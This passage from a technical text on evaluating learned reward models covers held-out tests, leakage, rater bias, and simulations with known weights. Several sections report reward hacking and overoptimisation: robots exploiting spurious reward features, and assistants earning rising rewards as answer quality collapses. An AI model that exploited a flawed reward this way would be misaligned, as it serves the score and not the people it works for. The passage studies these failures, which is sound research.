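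The loss measures prediction error on a scale from 0 to 1. A is its average variance within one person's choices, and B is the variance between people's average losses. The bound holds for any model fixed in advance, so it covers a held-out test. For example, if A = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a thousand people who judge one pair each give a margin of 0.02. Ten people who judge a hundred pairs each give a margin of 0.27, and even unlimited choices from those ten would barely reduce it. A company that tests its model on a million ratings from thirty contractors therefore learns much more about how well the model predicts those contractors' choices than about how well it predicts other people's.

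### Leakage between the parts

All of these claims assume that no information from the held-out ratings reaches the fitted model. Such leakage makes the test error too low. An obvious cause is a duplicate, such as the same answer appearing in both parts with a different greeting. Comparisons can leak even without duplicates. If the training part shows that the user prefers A to B and B to C, a model can correctly predict the held-out choice between A and C just by memorizing which answers won. Splitting the answers before pairing them prevents this, because no answer then appears in both parts.

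Researchers also cause leakage when they try many models on one test set and report the best. On 100 comparisons, a model that guesses at random scores 50% on average, but the best of twenty such models will score about 59%. The usual precaution is to split the data into one part for fitting, one for choosing between models, and one that nobody looks at until the end.

With language models, leakage can come from a benchmark's prompts. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardBench 2* that most earlier benchmarks for reward models reused prompts from tests of finished assistants. If such a benchmark seems to predict how well assistants do on those tests, the shared prompts may be part of the reason. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 come from unreleased conversations with real users, and Malik and colleagues checked every prompt for overlap with twenty common evaluations.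 Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Leakage may not be the cause of that drop, because the new benchmark has harder material and models must pick the best of four answers instead of two, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%.

### A formula for the test error

When ratings follow a linear model, a short formula shows which mistakes in the weights a held-out test can detect. Let v stand for the weights that govern the user's ratings. These may differ from the true weights w, for example if flattery sways the ratings against the user's considered view. Let x be an answer's features after subtracting their averages in the test data, and subtract the average rating from each rating as well. A centred rating is then

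y = v·x + e

where e is noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ², unrelated to the features. The estimate ŵ predicts ŵ·x, so its error is

y − ŵ·x = e − (ŵ − v)·x

Squaring the right-hand side gives e², minus 2e(ŵ − v)·x, plus the square of (ŵ − v)·x. The average of e² is σ². The middle term averages zero because the noise is unrelated to the features. The average of the last term depends on Σ, the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies in the test data and how each pair of features varies together. The result is

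expected squared error = σ² + (ŵ − v)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − v)

For two features whose weights are wrong by d₁ and d₂, the second part is d₁²Σ₁₁ + 2d₁d₂Σ₁₂ + d₂²Σ₂₂.

No weights can bring the expected error below σ², which is large for people who rate inconsistently. The rest of the error depends on the test data as much as on the weights. If every answer in the test set is equally polite, for instance, the weight on politeness can be wrong by any amount without affecting the result.

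### When features move together

Take two features, correctness and confidence, each scaled to have a variance of 1, with a correlation of ρ between them. Suppose the user's ratings follow weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimate swaps them. The weights are then wrong by −0.6 and 0.6, and the extra test error is

0.36 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.36ρ = 0.72(1 − ρ)

The swap raises the test error by 0.72 if the features are uncorrelated, but by only 0.036 if their correlation is 0.95 because the assistant usually sounds confident when it is right and hesitant when it is wrong. With a noise variance of 0.5, the smaller increase takes the test error from 0.5 to 0.536. For normally distributed features, it takes about 20 test ratings to make the larger difference twice its standard error, and about 230 for the smaller one. At a correlation of 1, the difference disappears and the weights are no longer identifiable.

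Suppose the assistant has to choose between two new drafts. The first is correct but hesitant, one standard deviation above average on correctness and one below on confidence. The second is wrong but confident, one below on correctness and one above on confidence. Under the user's weights, the first draft is worth 0.6 and the second −0.6, while the swapped weights reverse these values. An assistant using the swapped weights would therefore choose the second draft, with a regret of 1.2. The test set would almost never have included such a draft, because when the correlation is 0.95, the gap between an answer's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the gap in these drafts is 2.

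Counting correctly predicted choices instead of averaging squared errors does not solve the problem. The two sets of weights disagree on 34% of random pairs when the features are unrelated, but on only 6% when their correlation is 0.95.

Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared regression with models that put all predictors on a common scale and weight them equally. For graduate students' grades at Illinois, predictions from equal weights had a correlation of 0.60 with the actual grades. The correlation was 0.57 for regression weights, tested on students not used to fit them, and averaged 0.33 for human judges. Regression was better at distinguishing psychosis from neurosis, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.34 for equal weights. Equal weights work only if someone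 has already chosen relevant predictors and knows whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

The formula helps to explain this success. In the example above, equal weights of 0.5 and 0.5 add 0.18(1 − ρ) to the expected error, or 0.009 at a correlation of 0.95. Weights fitted to a limited number of ratings also add error. With a noise variance of 0.5, a regression needs about 110 ratings before its expected extra error falls below 0.009. If the features are uncorrelated, equal weights add 0.18, and the regression needs fewer than ten ratings to do better. Equal weights are therefore a useful baseline. If the fitted weights do not predict held-out ratings better than equal weights do, the test gives no reason to believe that the user cares more about correctness than about confidence.

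### When the ratings misstate the user's view

The formula compares the estimate with v, the weights behind the ratings, and not with the weights the user would endorse. Suppose that half of all answers contain flattery, independently of their other features, and that flattery adds 0.3 stars to the user's ratings. On reflection, the user thinks it should add nothing. A feature that is present half the time has a variance of 0.25, so the endorsed weights have an extra test error of

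0.3² × 0.25 = 0.0225

The biased weights have no extra error, so the held-out test ranks them above the endorsed ones. With a noise variance of 0.5, the difference reaches twice its standard error at about 360 test ratings, and every further rating strengthens the evidence for the weights that the user would reject. Prediction cannot settle the earlier choice between the sincere and the swayed explanation.

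### Ratings that users choose to give

The derivation also assumes that the noise is unrelated to the features, which can fail when users choose what to rate. Suppose an answer earns two stars, plus one if it is correct and one if it is flattering, and the user's mood then adds or removes a star with equal probability. Half the answers are correct and half are flattering, independently. The user rates an answer only if its total, including the mood adjustment, is at least three stars.

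A wrong, unflattering answer now gets a rating only when the user is in a good mood, whereas a correct, flattering answer gets one in any mood. Good moods therefore raise the observed ratings of answers that lack these features, which makes the features seem to matter less. Regression on the observed ratings estimates the weights on correctness and flattery at 0.43 each, although both are really 1. The fitted model also predicts held-out ratings of the same kind better than the true model does, with a squared error of 0.46 compared with 1.00. If the user had to rate every answer, the fitted model's error would be 1.67 and the true model's would be 1.00.

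Statisticians call such ratings "missing not at random" because the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) compared the ratings users of an online music service had chosen to give with the same users' ratings of ten songs picked at random. The random songs got much lower ratings, and most of those surveyed said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

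If researchers know how likely each rating was to appear, they can correct for selection by dividing each observed error by that probability. One rating from a group that rarely responds then stands for many missing ones. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, used this method for fitting as well as testing. It reduced the squared error on the random songs from the music service from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller study, 290 people rated 24 coats of their own choice and 16 random ones, and the error on the random coats fell from 1.20 to 1.09. The method cannot help with the user in the example, who never rates an answer that deserves fewer than three stars, because weighting cannot replace ratings that had no chance of appearing. A developer would have to ask for ratings of a few answers picked at random.

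### When a system optimises the estimate

Correlations between features in the test data are more dangerous when a system searches for whatever the estimated reward scores highest, because the search can lead to cases where those features are no longer correlated. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient, and scratching an itch. Each task had a known reward, which the researchers used to label pairs of robot trajectories. They trained a small neural network on 52,326 labelled pairs and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 separate trajectories. Then they trained one robot with the learned reward and another with the true one.

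| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward function gave a higher score to the robot that failed than to the robot trained on the true reward. Poor training of the robots therefore does not explain the failures.

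In the feeding task, almost every training trajectory approached the patient's mouth from the front. On those paths, the distance from spoon to mouth and the signed difference between their positions rise and fall together. The network relied on the signed difference, which keeps improving as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, faster joint movement happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing joint speeds and other irrelevant features from the network's input greatly improved performance.

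Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of rater error. With two of them, the learned rewards had test accuracy at least as high as with perfect labels, but the robots performed far worse. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

Leaving out a feature was just as harmful. When the network could not observe the food, feeding success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time. In the running example, a model without a feature for correctness might learn to reward confidence instead.

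Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards directly. On the training trajectories, the rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the truth than those learned from clean labels, but they were further from it on the states that the robots visited later. This matches the formula for linear models, where the same wrong weights can produce a small or a large error depending on the test data. The experiment used neural networks and artificial labels, so its failure rates do not apply to a short list of weights fitted to a person's ratings, but it shows that a learned reward can have test accuracy above 95% and still produce useless behaviour.

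New surroundings can also change how well an estimate performs when the reward is a weighted sum. Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew random pairs of weights, treated one as the user's and the other as the estimate, and compared how well the estimate did in two versions of the same task. The correlation between the two results averaged 0.44 for a mobile robot, 0.48 for a simulated car and 0.80 for an arm that serves drinks.

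### Does accuracy predict a better assistant?

Language model developers usually judge a reward model by how often it scores the preferred answer above the rejected one in a fixed set of examples. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since developers want a good assistant and the reward model is only a means to it.

The evidence is better for choosing answers than for training. In best-of-N sampling, the assistant writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with the quality of answers chosen this way. For proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the assistant itself, the scores were helpful but not enough to pick a reward model. Results could get much worse if the reward model and the assistant came from different base models, however well the reward model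 had scored.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. They used a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true reward to measure how accurate each of the 13 models was and how much training with it improved the language models. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The stand-in is itself a fitted model, but the trends were similar with a different stand-in and with a language model as the judge.

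Part of the reason is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though some affect training more than others. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, the tendency to give an answer grows at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose an assistant gives a bad answer 39% of the time, a mediocre one 60% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.31. The tendency to give the mediocre answer grows at 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114 and the tendency to give the excellent one at 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007, so the assistant at first learns to give the mediocre answer more often. If a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01, and the tendency to give the mediocre answer starts to shrink while the tendency to give the excellent one grows. This reward model would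 still lose marks on an accuracy test because it doesn't rank the mediocre answer above the bad one.

Shang and colleagues therefore propose a measure that doesn't penalize a wrong ranking when the rejected answer scores below the average of the assistant's own answers. It usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement was also below 0.4.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. When a reward model gives all of an assistant's answers nearly the same score, the scores provide little information for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) studies this problem, and its experiments measure accuracy separately on the assistant's own answers and on answers from elsewhere. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters did well on a fixed set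 of examples, but late in training it gave almost identical rewards to the four answers in each group that the researchers examined. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters distinguished more between answers and produced the best assistant in the comparison. The researchers examined only eight groups per judge, so this is mainly an illustration of the problem.

A reward model can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, it might prefer a sympathetic reply because the reply uses bullet points. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that write an explanation before choosing between answers. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. Yet an assistant trained with one of them kept improving, while an assistant trained with the other got steadily higher rewards as the quality of its answers collapsed. On one benchmark,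 the reward model behind the collapse gave a poor reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other.

Across the judges in that study, accuracy correlated with the quality of the resulting assistants at 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of examples with both the right choice and a sound reason correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. On the benchmark with the clearest plot, all the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation to correlate with quality. A single language model also wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them.

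The evidence is thinner for individual preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of generally good answers in which one meets a particular user's stated needs and the other avoids them. The best reward model chose correctly in at most 75.94% of pairs in any subject area. Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer an assistant, but across six reward models the rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Older benchmarks did worse, at 0.14 or below, but the study is too small to show that any of these benchmarks predicts how a reward model will steer an assistant.

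Sometimes the test measures a different output from the one a system uses. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a robot's reward model compared successful and failed attempts with an average accuracy of 98.3% on the four tasks used for reinforcement learning. Robots trained with this version scored 19.4% on the study's performance measure, compared with 36.7% for an alternative. The robots' rewards came from estimates of progress at each moment, which comparisons between whole attempts do not test directly.

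Some evidence does link higher accuracy to better choices. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) had language models score a fixed set of robot trajectories and measured regret, the loss from taking the trajectory with the highest score. Random choice had a regret of 0.81. A model that ordered 61% of pairs correctly had a regret of 0.58, and two models at 65% had regrets of 0.50 and 0.51. Accuracy and regret were measured on the same trajectories, and nothing searched for new ones. An assistant that picks among a few drafts is in a similar position, so held-out accuracy is more informative about it than about an assistant that trains on the estimated reward for weeks.

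### Making the test harder

For choices among familiar cases, a low test error even limits the possible harm. If an assistant uses ŵ to choose between drafts A and B and picks the worse one, the loss, valued by the weights behind the ratings, is at most

|(v − ŵ)·(x(A) − x(B))|

When both drafts come at random from the same source as the test data, the mean square of this quantity is twice the extra test error. For the swapped weights at a correlation of 0.95, the extra error was 0.036, so the root-mean-square regret is at most 0.27. The earlier loss of 1.2 required drafts that this source almost never produces.

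The test is also good at exposing bad models. If people's choices are reasonably consistent and a model cannot predict them, something is wrong with its features, its weights or its response model. Checking each kind of question separately helps, because an overall average can hide a failure. *DualEval* (2026) checked a public reward model against human choices and found it 71% accurate on mathematics but only 57% accurate on coding. With 195 coding pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the model may have done little better than guessing on coding.

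Researchers can expose more errors by choosing test cases where features that usually rise and fall together do not. If every test answer is either correct and hesitant or wrong and confident, the correlation is −1 and, by the formula, swapping the weights adds 1.44 to the prediction error, forty times as much as at a correlation of 0.95. More generally, a researcher who cannot decide between two sets of weights should ask the user about pairs of answers that the two sets rank differently.

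Some benchmarks for reward models already work this way. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes RM-Bench, which uses deliberate errors and superficial polish to set substance against style. A model that has only learned to prefer polished writing does badly on it. RewardBench 2 includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model loses points on these questions if its scores for two correct answers differ by more than its scores for a correct answer and a wrong one.

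Choosing test items deliberately cannot correct a bias in the ratings themselves. If the user gives extra stars for flattery in every kind of answer, a test set that separates flattery from correctness will measure that bonus more precisely, and weights that include it will still score better. One section of the original RewardBench avoids this problem because the preferred answer is often the less sycophantic one. But the benchmark's designers chose those answers, so a developer who uses such labels to check one user's weights is assuming that the user would agree with the designers.

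## Experiments in which the true weights are known

Researchers can simulate a user whose weights they choose, then measure how far an estimate is from those weights and how much regret results from using it. Whether the results apply to real people depends on how closely their responses resemble the simulated user's.

### Recovering planted weights

In a recovery test, the researcher chooses weights for a simulated user, picks answers for that user to rate, generates ratings with a response model, fits weights to the ratings, and compares the fitted weights with the chosen ones. A single run might succeed by luck, so the researcher repeats the procedure for many simulated users and varies the noise and the number of ratings.

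For example, let the planted weights be 2.25 stars for correctness, 1.5 for confidence and 0.75 for flattery, and let half the answers have each feature, independently of the others. Each rating is the value of the answer plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ, without rounding to whole stars. After n ratings, regression estimates each weight with a standard error of about

σ / √(0.25n) = 2σ / √n

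With 50 ratings and noise of one star, the standard error is 0.28, and about 3% of simulated users get a higher fitted weight on flattery than on confidence. If the noise is two stars, the share rises to about 17%, and 200 ratings are needed to bring it back to 3%. A developer can use these figures to decide how many ratings to ask for.

The planted weights should also vary in sign and size. If they are all positive, the test leaves out users who dislike flattery, and a method that forces every weight to be non-negative will pass. Planted weights near zero favour methods that pull estimates towards zero, as Sharma and colleagues' regression did.

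Failing a recovery test is strong evidence against a method. If the method cannot recover the weights of a simulated user who behaves as the method assumes, there is little reason to trust its estimates for a real person.

### Simulated users who depart from the model

The simulated user above follows exactly the model that the regression assumes. This makes the test too easy because it excludes errors caused by a wrong response model. Researchers can make the test harder by keeping the fitting method and changing the rule that generates the responses.

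A simulated user has log-odds weights set to 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69, in the 3:2:1 ratio of the running example. The table shows what a Bradley-Terry fit gives after the user makes unlimited choices between answers that differ in one feature.

| How the simulated user chooses | Correctness | Confidence | Flattery | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the Bradley-Terry model | 2.08 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 3:2:1 |
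| Picks at random 10% of the time | 1.73 | 1.21 | 0.62 | 2.8:2:1 |
| Overlooks factual errors half the time, then picks at random | 0.82 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1.2:2:1 |
| Lets flattery count double by mistake | 2.08 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 3:2:2 |

Occasional random choices do little harm here. Overlooking errors does much more, because it pushes the fitted weight on correctness below the weight on confidence. An assistant using these weights would prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one.

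In all four cases, the fitted model exactly reproduces how often each kind of choice occurs, so a held-out test on similar pairs would not detect the mistake that the simulation reveals. However, the simulation cannot show which row describes a real user.

The five-star limit can also distort the inferred weights. Suppose a generous user gives two stars to an answer with none of the three features, and their true weights are 2, 1 and 1. An answer with all three is worth six stars to them, but they can give only five. If they rate all eight combinations without noise, regression gives weights of 1.75, 0.75 and 0.75, which are too low because the limit lowered the top rating.

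*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the easy test. Its method starts with a faulty reward function written by a person and learns a correction from comparisons. The method needed far fewer comparisons to match or beat every alternative on tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in its reward. But the simulated labels came from a Bradley-Terry model, which the method also assumes when it learns the correction. Real people might have to make many more comparisons for the same result.

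The easy test is still useful for showing which way of responding would be most informative. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* compares two ways on 100 randomly generated versions of a delivery game. Some simulated people judged clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards in the clip, and others by how far the clip fell short of the best course of action. Each fit used the response model that generated its data. The shortfall model led to near-optimal behaviour in more games at every sample size, with and without noise, and 86% of the comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level. Researchers who could choose how people respond would therefore want them to judge clips by shortfall, but the simulations do not show whether people judge clips this way.

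### Similar weights, different rewards

Wilde and Alonso-Mora show that scoring a recovery test by the distance between the fitted and planted weights can mislead. In their example, a robot drives at constant speed along paths made of straight lines and circular arcs. The user prefers paths that are shorter and have less jerk, a measure of sudden changes in acceleration, and gives length and jerk a weight of 0.5 each. Estimate A has weights of 0.4 on length and 0.6 on jerk, and estimate B has 0.6 and 0.4. Both have an alignment of 0.98 with the user's weights and a mean squared error of 0.01.

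| Weights the robot uses | Reward in task 1 | Regret in task 1 | Reward in task 2 | Regret in task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| Estimate A | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| Estimate B | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

In the first task, B causes more than six times as much regret as A. In the second task, which has a different destination, only B is perfect. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also report the relative reward, a ratio that equals 1 when the robot does as well as it would with the user's own weights. In the second task, this ratio is 0.95 for A and must be 1 for B, although the paper prints B's value as .1.

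The order can reverse because the robot's path does not change smoothly with the weights. Many different weights produce the same tight detour around an obstacle, but once the weight on length is high enough, the robot passes on the other side. An error in the weights has no effect if it leaves the path unchanged, but a slightly larger error can put the robot on a much worse route.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove two worst-case theorems:

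- If the alignment is below 1, however close to it, the regret has no upper limit.
- However high an estimate's relative reward is in a training task, short of a perfect guarantee, there are test tasks for which no lower bound above zero holds.

A short argument shows why regret can grow without limit. If ŵ and w have different proportions, there is some change in the features, d, that is an improvement under the estimate and a loss under the true weights:

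ŵ·d > 0 and w·d < 0

If the system chooses between an option and a copy of it whose features differ by t times d, it takes the copy and the user loses t × |w·d|. This loss can grow without limit only if the features can, and in the running example they lie between 0 and 1. If the user's true weights there are 2, 1 and 1 and the estimated weights are 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75, the regret from choosing a draft cannot exceed 0.67 stars.

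To see how alignment and reward are related in less extreme cases, Wilde and Alonso-Mora used the same three robot problems as in their comparison of training and test tasks. For each problem, they drew 100 random lists of weights, treated some as users' weights and all as possible estimates, and repeated this with 40 different sets of lists.

| | Mobile robot | Simulated car | Arm serving drinks |
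|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Mean Pearson correlation between alignment and relative reward | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Lowest and highest correlation | −0.30, 0.96 | −0.39, 0.96 | −0.06, 0.87 |
| Mean rank correlation | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

For some users, reward rose almost linearly with alignment. For others, most estimates with an alignment above 0.5 earned close to the best possible reward, so alignment understated their quality. In some of the mobile robot's tasks, alignment overstated quality, and estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 scored below 0.25 on a normalised scale of relative reward.

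The estimates in these simulations were random lists of positive numbers, not the output of a learning method. Two such lists with eight entries have an average alignment of about 0.75. A good learning method would produce estimates much closer to the user's weights, and the correlation could be different for those estimates. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also note that their planning problems are simple and that they have not worked out which kinds of features make the mismatch worse. Their results are still a good reason to report regret as well as alignment, and to measure regret on several tasks like those the system will face.

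### Teaching people a reward

Researchers can also teach real people a reward function. They then know what those people are supposed to value, without having to invent a rule for how people respond.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes an experiment of this kind with the delivery game. Participants learned to drive a van across a grid. They earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost one or two for each step, depending on the road surface. A coin added a point and a roadblock subtracted one. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars. After some practice, each participant judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 choices by 50 people.

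Because the researchers knew the reward, they could compare response models without estimating the weights. They fitted only the overall scale of the reward and measured how well each model predicted held-out choices. The average loss (negative log-likelihood per choice) was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for the shortfall model, compared with 0.69 for giving each option a 50% chance. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54%, 57% and 50% for the participants' actual answers. The shortfall model described people better, but it still left most of the uncertainty about their choices. Part of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because participants could say that two clips were equally good, and each such answer has a loss of at least 0.69 whatever the model predicts.

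The better response model helped most when data were scarce. It led to near-optimal driving more often when there were between 18 and 90 choices, while both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 or more. A wrong response model can thus do little damage in a simple task, but this result also depended on which clips people saw. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the partial-return model, and without those comparisons that model led to worse driving than moving at random.

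People's responses also depend on how researchers ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants the reward for the delivery game, then tried to make them follow one response model or the other. In one experiment, the screen displayed each clip's partial return or shortfall. In others, participants learned to calculate these numbers themselves, or answered a differently worded question. The table shows whether participants' choices moved significantly towards the intended model, compared with a control group's.

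| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed a number for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to calculate the number | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the question | 9 | Yes | No |

Compared with the control question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people slightly towards partial return, while asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random outcomes, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider how well off the van was at the end of the clip, but the only significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions.

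All groups in an experiment had learned the same reward, so these shifts are best explained as changes in how people turned that reward into choices. A response model therefore describes how people answer a particular question on a particular screen. If a developer tests the model with one question and then rewords the question, the test may no longer apply.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the *p*-values suggest. The tests compare individual choices, but choices by the same person are probably related, and most groups had only nine or ten people. The effects of displaying the numbers are the most secure, because they were tested with about forty people per group.

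When people's choices followed the assumed preference model more closely, the rewards learned from those choices were usually better, but not always. In the same game, people who had learned to calculate partial return followed the partial return model more closely than the control group did, but the rewards fitted to their choices led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to known identification problems with partial return.

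A similar experiment could test whether flattery sways ratings. Participants could learn that a client values correctness and confidence in the ratio 3:2 and doesn't care about flattery, then rate answers on the client's behalf. A positive fitted weight on flattery would mean they had mistakenly given extra stars for it. The experiment would not show how much of a user's own weight on flattery is a mistake, since people may apply a client's rule more carefully than they judge answers for themselves. Some participants might also misremember the rule and try to apply different weights from the ones they were given.

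### Optimising against a stand-in for the truth

Tien and colleagues' robots show that a reward can predict well and still fail when a system optimises it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called its output the gold score. They generated 100,000 comparisons in which the answer with the higher gold score always won, then trained smaller reward models on 90% of these comparisons and used the smaller models to improve a language model's answers.

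The gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the language model's answers kept scoring higher on the smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. When the reward model picks the best of N answers, the change in the gold score is

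R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The score is highest at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar formula with log d in place of the second d.

Part of the problem is that optimisation selects answers with scores that are too high by chance. If the learned score is the true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, the expected true gain is the learned gain multiplied by

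Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

When the two variances are equal, an answer that appears to be two stars better than average is really one star better. The gains are therefore smaller than they look, but this effect never makes the true value fall as the learned score rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within the usual range of lengths, but a reward model that has learned this will also give high scores to excessively long ones.

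Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Above that number, more data raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues did not find a clear formula for the effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. They then used each reward model to choose among N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. The highest average gold score a reward model reached over all values of N grew roughly as a constant plus a multiple of √log M.

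Their explanation treats the values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is about σ√(2 log m) above the average when m is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so a system using them cannot, on average, find anything better than the best of 2M draws. Aouad and colleagues prove that a limit of this form applies with or without noise in the labels. They also show that the KL divergence the system is allowed should grow only in proportion to log M, because allowing more risks over-optimisation.

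If the curve continued beyond the data, another gain as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would require about 1.2 billion comparisons. This figure is uncertain because growth in proportion to log M fits the smallest reward model's results almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with the curve's 99.2%. If growth followed log M, 150 million comparisons would be enough. Growth in proportion to M or √M fits much worse.

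Aouad and colleagues also drew labels from a Bradley-Terry model instead of always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. This changed 33.6% of the labels, but the gold score still grew in roughly the same way. Such noise tends to average out over many comparisons, but a systematic bias, such as a bonus for flattery, doesn't.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, such as when labellers choose an answer that only appears to meet their wishes. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Researchers could simulate one such mismatch by adding a bonus for flattery to the gold score when generating labels and omitting it when evaluating the assistant. A method that passed would work for people biased in that way and to that degree. Success with planted weights or a gold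 score shows that a method works if people respond as the simulation assumes, but testing that assumption requires evidence from people.

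## Repeating the question and asking it in other ways

The simplest way to learn how people respond is to ask them the same question twice. If a user gives an answer four stars on Monday and three on Thursday, no one set of fixed weights can explain both ratings without some noise. Researchers can also ask for the same judgement in a different form, such as a choice instead of a rating, and check whether the responses imply the same weights.

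### How reliability limits prediction

Reliability is the degree to which a person gives the same rating when asked again. Let a rating y be the sum of a stable part t, which the person would repeat, and noise e, which is new each time and unrelated to t:

y = t + e, reliability = Var(t) / Var(y)

If the noise is equally large on both occasions, reliability equals the correlation between two sets of ratings of the same answers.

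A model cannot foresee the noise in a rating it has not seen, so its prediction m can only correlate with the rating through the stable part:

corr(m, y) = corr(m, t) × √reliability

Since corr(m, t) is at most 1, the model's correlation with a single set of ratings cannot exceed the square root of their reliability. If the reliability is 0.64, the maximum is 0.8, even for a model that has the user's exact weights. Such a model would still predict the user's new ratings better than their earlier ratings do. The earlier ratings correlate with the new ones at only 0.64 because they contain noise that the model's predictions don't have.

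Repeat ratings also provide an estimate of σ², the noise variance that limits how low the held-out error can go. Two ratings of the same answer differ by e₁ − e₂, which has a mean square of 2σ². If the mean squared difference between the user's repeat ratings is 1.0, the estimate of σ² is 0.5. Recommender researchers use the term "magic barrier" for the lowest error that any algorithm can reach. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* describes a study that set out to measure it from inconsistencies in users' ratings in a commercial film community.

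Subtracting this floor from the error on a held-out test gives the part that comes from faults in the model. If the test error is 0.9 and noise accounts for 0.5, that part is 0.4. If the test error is 0.52, more work on the model would hardly improve its predictions of these ratings.

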